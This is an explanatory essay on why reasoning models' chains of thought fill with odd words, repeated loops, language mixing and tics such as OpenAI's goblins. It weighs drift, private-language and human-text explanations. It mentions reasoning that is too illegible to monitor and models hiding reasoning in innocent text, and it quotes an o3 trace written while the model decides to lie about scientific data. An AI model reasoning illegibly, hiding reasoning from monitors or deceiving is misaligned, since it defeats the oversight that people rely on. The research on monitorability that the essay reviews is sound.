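A penalty for moving away from a reference model should also slow drift. One commenter on the typology pointed out that such a penalty can preserve pointless behaviour. For example, a program trained by reinforcement learning to land a simulated spacecraft may keep firing its rockets at random after touchdown, because the untrained program did so.

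OpenAI found that "watchers" and similar words in o3's traces had shifted towards one meaning, whereas random drift should have changed their meanings in different directions. This is weak evidence against drift, because the researchers found these words by reading traces for talk of oversight and would have missed any words that had shifted towards other meanings.

### Words that set off a useful step

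In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose adopts Biddulph's term but changes the idea so that the odd text has a function. He does this because, in one of his experiments, a model's accuracy fell sharply when it had to answer from only the readable part of its trace. A language model runs its whole network once for each token it writes, and researchers call each run a forward pass. Jose suggests that an odd token contains no reasoning itself but triggers a pass in which useful reasoning happens. Meaningless text can at least sometimes serve this purpose. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 paper in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought.

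Jose also suggests why the text decays. He cites research in which training worked better when it ignored the 80% of tokens the model was most certain about. The most important tokens linked one line of reasoning to the next. If training concentrates on those links, the wording around them may decay. He therefore expects odd traces to work about as well as readable ones, with perhaps more odd text on hard questions, which need more links.

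Biddulph replied that "vestigial" means useless, so a token that triggers reasoning can't be vestigial. He conceded that useless text might matter in a loose sense, because a model used to seeing certain meaningless tokens could become confused without them, as he thinks the loan model did. Jose thinks the token prompts the next step, whereas Biddulph thinks the step would have come anyway and the missing token only confuses the model.

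Biddulph proposed testing whether the unreadable tokens are leftovers by deleting them from a model's traces, or replacing them with dots, and fine-tuning the model on the edited traces with the original answers. If accuracy recovers after plain deletion, the tokens were vestigial. If it recovers only with dots, the extra forward passes mattered but the particular words didn't. If neither works, the words probably carried information. The test would have to measure accuracy on new questions, because fine-tuning could teach the model the old answers. Jose had wanted to run a similar test but never did. Another commenter gave 90% odds that the models Jose studied would lose no more than 3% in accuracy, and Jose guessed that the loss would be larger for traces as garbled as o3's.

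### What each version predicts

1a3orn spells out what removal should do to spandrels and to drift. Most of the other entries below follow from the mechanisms.

| Version | Accuracy if the text disappears | Frequency during training | Same words in separate runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spandrel | Little or no loss | Grows with the reasoning it follows | Only if the starting model tends to stumble on them |
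| Vestigial | No loss once the model adjusts | Rises while it accompanies success, then freezes | Often, since each run starts with the same habits |
| Drift | No loss | Wanders up or down | Rarely |
| Jose's trigger | Some loss | Rises, perhaps more on hard questions | Not necessarily, since many words could do the job |

The removal column doesn't separate the versions well, because an immediate loss could also come from confusion. A better test for drift is whether the same quirk recurs in separate runs. Suppose a harmless word starts out in 1% of the places where it could appear. If the average push on it is zero, its average frequency over many separate runs stays at roughly 1%. It can then reach 50% in no more than about one run in 50, since any more would raise the average above 1% even if the word vanished from all the others. Two independent runs would both reach 50% in no more than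 about one in 2,500 pairs.

### Why ten times, and why "marinade"?

Ten repetitions of one word could be an accident, even though they look too regular to be one. Language models have a well-known bias towards repetition, and a commenter on 1a3orn's typology suggested that training could reinforce it by chance. Suppose that after each use of a word there is a fixed chance that the model writes it again. At 50%, the average run is two words long, and about one run in 500 reaches ten. At 90%, the average run is ten words long, and 39% of runs reach ten. A change in this one tendency can therefore make long runs common without the model learning to write a word ten times. Chance also affects loops more strongly than single words, because a word that appears ten times in a correct attempt is reinforced ten times.

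*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) describes small models that learned to finish readable solutions with hundreds of repeated symbols, often without losing accuracy. This shows that long repetition can be harmless. But unlike ordinary training, the training in this study rewarded the models for moving away from the reference model, so the result doesn't show that outcome-only training would produce such repetition.

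o3's quirks may have a different cause. Its longest loops come from the finished model, and Schoen says in the discussion under 1a3orn's essay that safety training, which acted directly on the trace, seems to have caused almost all of them. 1a3orn had used one of those loops to argue that the quirks are spandrels.

The choice of words is harder to explain, though the comparison with web text accounts for part of it. A word that makes up one in a thousand words of web text can be at most a thousand times as common in the models' reasoning, so it could not come near the ratio for "marinade". Noise could have made many ordinary words more common without anyone noticing.

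That doesn't explain why the same words recur across models. "Illusions" appears in the traces of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but these are probably not independent cases. One participant in the discussion suggested that they share a base model, and 1a3orn guessed that OpenAI trained the later ones on o3's traces. Either way, a single accident could have spread to all of them.

The small models give a cleaner test. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects* trained them on school maths at a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for unpredictable text. At that temperature, a token that was one-millionth as likely as the most likely token becomes one ten-thousandth as likely. Nonsense tokens became more common while accuracy held steady or rose, and the reasoning between them remained readable. Many of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different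 random seeds.

Drift alone should rarely lead separate runs to the same odd tokens. But the runs shared a starting model and settings, so the starting model may have favoured certain tokens that training then amplified. The researchers suggest checking how likely those tokens were before training. If they were unusually likely, the nonsense could still be useless, but chance alone would not explain which words appeared.

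The gibberish might not stay useless. A commenter on the post expected that, with enough further training, a model would start making some use of it, since using it occasionally should score at least as well as never using it. 1a3orn also thinks that a word could begin as a spandrel and later become part of the reasoning.

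## The view that the quirks help the model reason

Some researchers think the quirks spread for the same reason that R1-Zero's traces grew longer. On this view, training indirectly rewards Chinese words, strange vocabulary and repeated "waits", because attempts that contain them are right more often.

A Chinese phrase, a block of "illusions" and a "wait" are very unlikely to all help the model in the same way, so this view needs several mechanisms. The evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

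### A private language that works better

1a3orn calls one mechanism "new better language". Unlike in drift, each change to the model's language survives because it makes the model better at its task. A model starts using an English word in a slightly special sense because that sense is useful, as o3 may have done with "watchers". Other words follow, the links between them grow stranger, and after enough training outsiders can no longer read the result. Language mixing could end the same way. The model might alternate between English and Chinese in whole passages, then in sentences, then in single words, until the mixture becomes a creole.

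Language mixing is the quirk that most plausibly helps, since some ideas take fewer words in one language than in another. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, noted that R1's accuracy fell when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language. They asked whether a model would do better if it could think in any language, including computer code, and translate the result afterwards. They wrote within weeks of R1's release and did not test the idea.

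R1-Zero's reward did not favour brevity, so compact wording could raise it only by keeping an attempt within the token limit or by preventing mistakes, since each extra token is another chance to make one. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a mistake that ruins the answer. A trace of 10,000 tokens then fails this way about 9.5% of the time, and a trace of 8,000 tokens about 7.7%. Cutting a fifth of the length would improve accuracy by less than two percentage points, a small signal amid the noise of training.

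The larger objection is that a model rewarded only for correct answers doesn't have to find the most efficient wording, because a clumsy derivation earns the same reward as an elegant one if both reach the right answer. It is also doubtful that the odd shorthand saves any tokens.

One commenter on 1a3orn's typology argued that each token can carry more information even if the trace doesn't get shorter. The commenter treats the trace as a narrow channel from one forward pass to the next. A model about to write "plan" can call it firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. A free choice among eight equally likely words carries three bits of information, and punctuation, spacing and word counts could carry more. 1a3orn replied that the adjectives already mean different things, since a plan can be reasonable without being robust, and that a model gains little by giving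 them a second, secret meaning. 1a3orn also cited research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has, and that models struggle to hide reasoning in innocent text even when researchers train them to.

If a new language has emerged, removing its terms should greatly reduce accuracy. 1a3orn also expects word frequencies to follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as they do in human languages. In the simplest version of the law, the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. The test would have to cover only the odd vocabulary, because most words in a trace are ordinary English, which already follows the law. Even then, a match would be weak evidence, since random typing, with spaces separating the words, produces a roughly similar curve. A clear mismatch would be stronger evidence against a new language, for example if three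 or four words like "illusions" made up nearly all of the odd text.

### Filler that breaks a rut

Repetition such as "illusions illusions illusions" fails as a compact language because only the length of the run can carry a message. If runs average ten words, that length carries at most about 4.7 bits, less than two of the adjectives above carry.

Under 1a3orn's "context refresh" explanation, the words have no meaning but still help the model reason. Everything a model has written stays in its context and influences what it writes next, so a failed approach can lead to more attempts like it. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme example, in which a base model trying to find the smallest sphere that can hold any box of a given surface area and volume is still restating one algebraic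 identity at "Step 245". A model can't take a break from writing as a person might, but 100 or 1,000 tokens of filler could put some distance between the stale reasoning and a new approach.

1a3orn anticipates the objection that this explanation is too anthropomorphic, and replies that recent context strongly influences models, that stale context makes them worse, and that they probably have no single token for ignoring what came before. But filler doesn't delete the old text. The model can still read it through its attention mechanism, which lets each new token draw on all earlier ones, so a refresh works only if nearby text has more influence. The model can also get stuck repeating the filler, since the most likely word after ten "illusions" may well be another "illusions".

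This mechanism predicts that odd text comes in large blocks. o3's loops and GPT-5's rows of dots fit this prediction, but a lone "vantage" in a readable sentence does not. Removing the filler should lower accuracy somewhat, or at least the chance that one of several attempts succeeds, because the benefit comes from trying something different.

1a3orn also expects less filler from models that use tools, because running a command is another way to get unstuck. Meta's code model is evidence against this, since its gibberish increased especially on software-repair tasks, where it could run commands. But those attempts were also very long, so the comparison is inconclusive.

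One commenter suggested, much like Jose, that the repeated tokens trigger some computation inside the network. Another described silently chanting "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind, and thought a model might learn to do the same. If the chanting explanation is right, swapping "math" for "marinade" should spoil the effect, which Jose's account does not predict.

### Training on the forks alone

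The best-known evidence that the quirks are useful concerns entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when the probability is spread over several. It equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token and the sum is over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69.

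*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the study Jose drew on, measured entropy in more than a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote on competition maths. About half of the tokens had entropy below 0.01, meaning the model was practically certain what came next. Only a fifth had entropy above 0.672, which is about the uncertainty of a coin toss. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", and those with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas. The researchers call the high-entropy positions forks, because what the model writes there sets the direction of the reasoning.

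They then trained base models of three sizes with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded only correct answers. In one version every token contributed to the update, while in the other only the 20% with the highest entropy did.

| Base model | Average on six maths tests, all tokens | Same, top 20% only | 2025 AIME, all tokens | Same, top 20% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
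| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Ignoring four fifths of the tokens during training did not lower accuracy on average, and the larger models improved. Training the 8B model only on those tokens made it much worse. Sampling more randomly at the forks, where the reasoning could go several ways, also raised accuracy, while doing so elsewhere could produce nonsense. So training seems to help mainly by changing what the model does at places where words like "wait" occur.

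Part of this follows from the training rule. The push on a token's own score inside the network is the token's advantage multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. For the same advantage, a token at 50% therefore gets 500 times the push of one at 99.9%. Near-certain tokens contribute little to training, so dropping them changes little. This doesn't explain why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that updating only the forks preserves more variety in the model's attempts.

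The study also provides only limited evidence about quirks. A fork is a position where the model is undecided, whatever word it ends up writing, and the researchers did not test whether "wait" works better than another word in the same place. The comparison did not include "marinade" or Chinese phrases.

One result counts against the idea that training gives the model a new language. After 1,360 training steps, 86.7% of the positions where the 14B model was most undecided (its top 20%) were also in the base model's top 20%, compared with 20% expected by chance. The training did not penalize moving away from a reference model, so such a penalty can't explain the overlap. Training mostly changed what the model did where it had already been undecided. This fits a model that learned to use "wait" more effectively, but it is hard to reconcile with one that invented a vocabulary.

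### Inside the model at "wait"

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the internal state of a model as it writes "wait". They recorded the state, a long list of numbers, behind each token in traces of about 500 tokens. They also ran the correct answer through the model, then estimated how much each state revealed about that answer.

In six reasoning models, most states carried a modest and steady amount of information, but 0.5% to 4.8% of them carried far more. When the researchers converted each of these peak states into the word it was most likely to produce, they often got "So", "Hmm" or "Wait". The peaks were weaker in the models that developers had turned into these reasoning models.

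The finding is suggestive, but it concerns the state that produces "wait", which held the information before the model wrote the word. The researchers' mathematical argument has a similar gap. They show that the upper limit on a model's error rate falls as its states together hold more information about the answer, but only new information adds to that total. Their measurements score each state separately, so a peak could repeat information that earlier states already held.

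To make use of the peaks, the researchers also passed a model's state through one layer of the network a second time when the model wrote one of these words. One small model's score on the 2024 AIME rose by a fifth, but that exam has only 30 questions, so the gain may be one or two answers.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked more closely at a model's internal activity just before it writes "wait". They used a tool that splits this activity into thousands of patterns called features, and picked out the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Then they amplified these features one at a time while a small model trained on R1's traces looked for three primes that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its first approach, recalled unrelated facts, wrote that it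 didn't know, or wrapped up.

Several of these behaviours came from features that make "wait" less likely, which suggests that the model is choosing among several moves at that point and that "wait" marks one of them. Amplifying the features that make "wait" more likely often produced only "WaitWait" over and over, so some verbal loops may simply come from an overactive feature.

The behaviours did not reliably help, either. On 100 maths problems, the unmodified model got 81 right. When researchers amplified four features one at a time, it got 84, 81, 79 and 61 right, and its answers grew 21% to 45% longer. They amplified each feature whether or not a problem called for it, so the test shows only that more reconsidering isn't better in general.

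### What a doubt is worth

A model can act on a doubt it never writes down, because attention lets later tokens draw on the internal states behind earlier ones. Kim and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that a doubt helps only if the model writes it down because later tokens depend on the text so far and an unwritten doubt leaves no trace there. Writing "wait" may still make the doubt harder to ignore, and the researchers tested this directly.

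Researchers collected wrong attempts by two base models, cut them off between 20% and 90% of the way through, and let the models continue. Inserting "Wait, is that correct?" at the cut led the models to correct around 15% of the attempts. Without an inserted phrase, they corrected some attempts that were cut early but almost none cut at the 90% mark. "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" worked nearly as well, so the effect doesn't depend on the word "wait".

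The experiment rightly held everything before the phrase fixed, because the training rule also acts on choices within a given context. But the researchers did not try a neutral phrase of the same length, so it is hard to tell whether the models needed doubt or just an interruption, which would be enough under the context refresh explanation. They also started only from wrong attempts, so the experiment could not show whether the phrase spoils right ones.

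Studies of ordinary traces give much less reason to think that "wait" helps. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely a model is to open a paragraph with a given word. In a 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's traces, the average probability of "Wait" was 15.4% in right attempts and 25.8% in wrong ones. For "Alternatively", it was 3.7% and 9.0%.

However, training compares only attempts at the same question, while these figures pool all questions. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at an easy question and 16 at a hard one, and writes "wait" mostly on the hard one.

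| Question | Right attempts | Of these, with "wait" | Wrong attempts | Of these, with "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hard | 2 | 2 | 14 | 12 |

Overall, "wait" appears in a quarter of the right attempts and three quarters of the wrong ones. But on each question, attempts with "wait" succeed more often than attempts without it, and GRPO gives the word a net push of about +0.76 in both groups. GRPO can therefore reinforce a word on every question even when the word is more common in wrong attempts across the whole test.

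d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, did compare attempts at the same problem. They trained small models with GRPO and collected more than a million traces. Then they had another model, GPT-4o, mark every trace in which the reasoning changed direction midway, as when a model writes "wait" and drops its approach. Only about 6% did. For their smallest model, a maths trace with such a change was about 8 percentage points less likely to be right than one without, even on the same problem. If that is the whole story, training should discourage these changes.

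Even if changes of direction are linked to wrong answers, they may not cause the errors, because a model tends to change direction when its attempt is already going badly. To test the effect directly, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had the models answer each question and then try again after a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. On the second try, the models corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, whereas chance alone would have made those numbers about equal. On cryptic crosswords, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. The cue also told the models to think step by step, so the gains can't be attributed to "wait" alone.

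If doubt is useful, it should appear more on hard problems, where there are more mistakes to catch. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) reports that human-sounding reflection becomes more frequent as difficulty rises, and that models that reflect this way more are less likely to get stuck in loops on complex problems. Kim and colleagues found more doubt words on the AIME than on easier tests. Some of that increase comes from length, since harder questions draw longer answers. But on the 2024 AIME, a model with 1.5 billion weights wrote "wait" 75% more often than one with 14 billion, and "perhaps" 235% more often. Longer answers alone would have raised both words by about the same proportion. No comparable evidence links "illusions" or stray Chinese to difficulty.

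Even when the habit of self-doubt is useful, most of the doubts are unnecessary. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 judge moments when reasoning models questioned themselves without any visible error. On average, only 24% of those doubts came when the model was on a wrong path. Outcome-only training puts little pressure on models to drop the rest, because it rarely penalizes extra text, while a check that catches a hidden mistake can raise the reward from 0 to 1. A model can therefore learn to write "wait" far more often than it needs to, even though the habit began because it helped.

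## The view that the quirks come from human text or other training stages

In both explanations so far, the odd habits come from outcome-only training, which either lets useless text survive or rewards text that helps. Some researchers suggest that a model may instead have picked up its habits from people's writing or from an older model's reasoning. A reward meant for something else may also have favoured a habit without anyone noticing.

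### Shorthand that saves nothing

1a3orn's essay *The unintelligibility is ours* argues, mostly from DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning traces, that the quirks come from human text. 1a3orn gave the model logic puzzles about the order of several events named after animals. Anyone can generate unlimited puzzles of this kind, so the model had almost certainly not seen these before, but they require only a narrow range of reasoning.

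The model's traces get terser as they go on. Near the start it writes fairly complete sentences and only sometimes drops a verb. Much later it writes in fragments and leaves out many verbs and spaces. Two crude measures show the same trend. Forms of "to be", such as "is" and "are", make up a shrinking share of the words, and the model more often omits the space after a punctuation mark, as in "1,2,3,4".

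*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists a length penalty and a language-consistency reward alongside the reward for right answers, so V3.2 was not trained on outcomes alone. A penalty on long traces could push a model to compress its notes, which could be the beginning of a private language.

If so, the new abbreviations should take fewer tokens than the words they replace. 1a3orn checked the ones V3.2 made up for the animals in one puzzle.

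| Word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

None of the four abbreviations saves a token, and two add one. The abbreviations did not save tokens later in the trace either. A passage that used them took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the full words took 89.

For a person writing, "Dg" is shorter than "Dog". The model gains nothing from using fewer letters, and its shorthand uses more tokens, which the length penalty presumably counts. This would be strange if training had shaped the shorthand for efficiency, but it is what one would expect if the model copies the way people jot things down. In the discussion under the essay, Biddulph agreed that the shorthand may follow the model's idea of human shorthand, and compared it to the useless reasoning in his own post.

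The length penalty may still play a part. Dropping "is" saves a token every time, so the penalty could favour a hurried style as a whole. In people's notes, clipped sentences and shortened names occur together, so a model that shifts towards clipped sentences may also pick up shortened names. These abbreviations add only three tokens to a passage of 89, too few for the penalty to remove them quickly.

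The token counts cover a few abbreviations and one passage, so they don't show that V3.2's shorthand is wasteful on average. A more direct test would be to give V3.2's base model the same puzzles, with a few lines of working to continue. If its notes also become terse and often use "Dg" and "Fs", the style was there before reinforcement learning.

### A typing error without a keyboard

1a3orn's other evidence comes from stray Chinese in the traces. Most of these words make sense in context, like the 至少 ("at least") in V3.2's English reasoning. A few times, though, 1a3orn has seen characters that make no sense but sound exactly like characters that would. In one trace the model wrote 也不知到, which is meaningless but sounds the same as 也不知道 ("also don't know"), because 到 and 道 are both pronounced *dào*.

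Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound of a word in Latin letters and choosing the characters from a list, so someone in a hurry can easily pick the wrong *dào*. A language model doesn't type this way, and if it got a character wrong at random, the sound would rarely match, because only a handful of the several thousand common characters are pronounced *dào*. A model that writes the wrong *dào* therefore very likely learned the mistake from people who had made it. There would be no particular reason for typing errors to appear in a language that the model had invented for its own use.

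1a3orn suggests that the mixture of Chinese and English comes from the notes of bilingual people thinking quickly through a problem. This would help explain why models switch languages in the middle of an argument, which ordinary single-language documents do not. But the typing error is better evidence for a human source than for a bilingual one, because Chinese speakers make the same error in chats and forum posts that contain no English. The model could have learned hurried English and hurried Chinese from separate texts and combined them itself.

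One argument that R1 developed a private language is that its accuracy dropped when DeepSeek penalized it for mixing languages. This argument would be weaker if R1 had learned the mixing from human notes. 1a3orn points out that the penalty would apply equally to bilingual working copied word for word from a person, and that accuracy could fall in that case too.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* offers a hint that some foreign words enter the reasoning through random sampling. Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens at each step. DeepSeek-AI found that using it during reinforcement learning, and applying the same restriction when updating the model, effectively preserved language consistency. The paper gives no figures, and V3.2 still occasionally mixes languages. But if excluding unlikely tokens reduces the mixing, some of the foreign words must begin as unlikely samples, which training can then reinforce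 when the attempt succeeds. Meta's fix for gibberish, discarding attempts that contain very unlikely tokens, works on the same principle.

### The words that no note-taker uses

After reading hundreds of traces from various open models, 1a3orn had the impression that they all imitate human shorthand. OpenAI's o3 is the main exception. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a trace in which o3 is deciding to lie about scientific data: "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". People in a hurry abbreviate, but they don't write "disclaim" twice or use "synergy" when no synergy is under discussion.

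The word counts by Schoen and colleagues are also evidence against human text as the source. They found that "overshadow" is up to about 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in web text. Web text contains few private notes, so the ratio would be somewhat smaller if the comparison text were more like the model's reasoning. But it is hard to think of any kind of human writing that uses the word as often as o3 does. Human text can explain why o3 has the word in its vocabulary, but something later in training must have made it so common.

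1a3orn treats the strangeness of the early OpenAI models as a separate kind, with several possible explanations. Human text may still explain part of it. One participant in the discussion compared o3's traces from before its safety training to personal notes typed on a phone, in a shorthand that had changed until nobody else could read it. This resemblance is not evidence that o3 copied such notes, and a shorthand that changes over time is closer to drift than to imitation.

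### Starting from an older model's reasoning

A model can also learn its habits from another model. DeepSeek-AI reports that, for V3.2, it first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train specialist models from the same base, covering mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, three kinds of work with tools, writing and general questions. The specialists then wrote the training data for the final model, which learned by imitation to perform almost as well as they did. Thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning closed the remaining gap.

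Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the example traces, whether or not it matters to the answer. Unlike outcome-only training, it computes no advantages, so the updates to irrelevant tokens don't cancel out. If the traces use some stock word in 3% of the places where it would fit, a model that imitates them perfectly will do the same. Text that doesn't affect the answer, which outcome-only training neither favours nor removes, therefore passes from the old model to the new one.

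Keeping only the examples with right answers doesn't help, and it can make the habit worse. Suppose half of an older model's attempts are right, and a stock word appears in 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones, or 6% overall. If a developer discards the wrong attempts, the word appears in 10% of the remaining examples, and a new model trained on them starts at that rate. If the next round of reinforcement learning penalizes movement away from this newly tuned model, the penalty will hold the word at 10%.

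DeepSeek-AI evidently expected R1 to inherit some habits from R1-Zero's traces, since it removed mixed language from them before using them as examples for R1. 1a3orn expects most developers to repeat imitation and reinforcement learning several times, and thinks the imitation stage largely determines the style of the reasoning.

There is much less public evidence for OpenAI's models. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, an OpenAI researcher said that the company had used o3 to write a "synthetic curriculum" that taught GPT-5 complex topics, according to a transcript by Coconote. OpenAI has not said that this material included o3's reasoning traces. The curriculum might have consisted entirely of explanations and exercises in ordinary prose, which would carry few of the habits found in the traces.

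1a3orn guessed that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 series on o3's traces. Another suggestion is that the models share a base. One commenter found 1a3orn's guess plausible but asked why OpenAI would not filter out the unreadable traces first. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have tried but found something odd in nearly every o3 trace, leaving no clean set to choose from. 1a3orn guessed that the company filtered lightly because it was wary of filtering heavily. Nobody outside OpenAI can check any of these guesses. Even if OpenAI did train the GPT-5 series on o3's traces, that explains only why a family of models shares a habit, and the first model must have got "illusions" from somewhere else.

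Readable reasoning can pass from one model to the next in the same way. According to another participant, Anthropic has said that it rewarded the content of its Claude models' traces until the 4.5 generation, and that later models still learned from the traces of earlier ones. That participant thinks a good starting point may be one reason some models' traces stay readable. Schoen draws nearly the opposite lesson from Claude, that readable traces should make people suspect the developer has shaped them. If the account of Anthropic's training is right, the two views are compatible, because pressure on one generation's traces would give the next generation a good starting point.

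### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest known case of a habit with a hidden cause, which the company traced to a reward for something else. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked the team to check for them too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look alarming at the time.

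Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they clustered in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a fashion spreading across the internet would have shown up more evenly, which counts against human text as the source.

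The playful instructions could explain some of this, but the count had also risen from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that its training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creatures higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets.

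Comparing outputs for the same task is the right method because training makes the same comparison. The reward was meant to encourage a style, and mentions of goblins happened to fit it.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not the ones elsewhere, since OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. So the company tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without those instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblins appeared in 1 in 100 Nerdy responses and 1 in 8,000 others, and training tripled the first rate, it roughly tripled the second too.

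A single shared change would produce equal proportional increases. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a rare word's score by 1.1 roughly triples its probability, whatever that probability was. If training raised the score of "goblin" by that much in a part of the network that every conversation uses, the word would become about three times as common everywhere and remain far more common in Nerdy responses. OpenAI did not look inside the network to confirm this, but it concluded that the habit had transferred.

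The habit then got into the training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and these now included mentions of creatures, which made later models more likely to mention them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, though most mentions of frogs were relevant.

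OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy responses were left out of the comparison. Employees noticed at once when they tried it in Codex.

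As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions to the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals", unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command for users who want the goblin references back. The instruction suppresses the words without changing the model's weights, so the tendency remains.

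OpenAI makes a strong case that the reward caused the habit, but it does not report retraining the same model without the reward, which would be the decisive experiment. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after the personality was removed, but dropping the instructions that prompted two thirds of them would have had that effect anyway. A better test of the repair will be a model trained from the start without the reward or creature-filled examples.

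### Rewards that nobody connected with the habit

The goblins in GPT-5.5 came from an earlier stage of training and a reward whose purpose had nothing to do with creatures. Someone who saw them only in GPT-5.5 could reasonably have concluded that they were never rewarded, because that model had no Nerdy personality and no developer wanted goblins in it. Other tics with no apparent cause could have a similar history.

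However, OpenAI observed the goblins in answers, and its Nerdy reward was for the style of a response. OpenAI does not report whether the goblins also appeared in reasoning traces. They might have, because the same weights produce both answers and traces, and the habit did spread from Nerdy conversations to ordinary ones. But that spread was from one set of instructions to another, which doesn't show that the habit also spread from answers to traces.

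Rewards can also act on reasoning traces directly by accident. OpenAI has a policy against grading traces during reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed that grader models could see them in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake and exposed the traces of several Claude models to graders in 8% of training episodes. A grader that can see the trace may score some styles of reasoning higher than others, even if its instructions do not mention the trace. A developer that says it did not grade the reasoning may therefore have done so unintentionally.

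These possibilities matter much more for some quirks than for others. R1-Zero had no neural grader, so a grader's hidden preference for Chinese words is very unlikely to explain its language mixing. The base model's bilingual training text remains the best candidate outside reinforcement learning. By contrast, o3's longest loops seem to come from safety training that acted on the trace itself, and OpenAI has not published a full list of the rewards it used at any stage.

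There is no evidence that any reward favoured "marinade" or "illusions" in o3, but OpenAI could check by repeating the goblin audit on o3's traces, comparing the scores each reward gave to attempts at the same task with and without the word. Outsiders can't do this because they have neither the rewards nor the attempts.

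## Whether outcome-only training makes the quirks more common

If a quirk comes from human text or an older model's traces, outcome-only training may have kept it without making it more common. The cleanest test would be to ask the same model the same questions, at the same settings, just before and just after that stage of training, and count how often the quirk appears each time. Outsiders can rarely do this because companies mostly release finished models, which have been through several other kinds of training, and a model that has had no reinforcement learning seldom writes traces long enough to compare.

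### A survey of fourteen models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose mostly studied finished models because those were what was available. He tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and removed the answer choices to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, and six versions of Claude. For comparison, he added DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and two smaller models trained to imitate R1.

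Jose cut each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each chunk for illegibility. A score of 1 means clear text, 3 means somewhat condensed text, and anything above 5 means text that is hard for a reader to monitor. He illustrates the scale with R1's response to a chemistry question about how many products a reaction can give. R1 starts by restating the question in plain English. In a chunk that scored 5, the name of the composer Sibelius appears in the middle of the word "benzyne". A chunk that scored 8 reads "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", and a few words later R1 gives its answer, 2.

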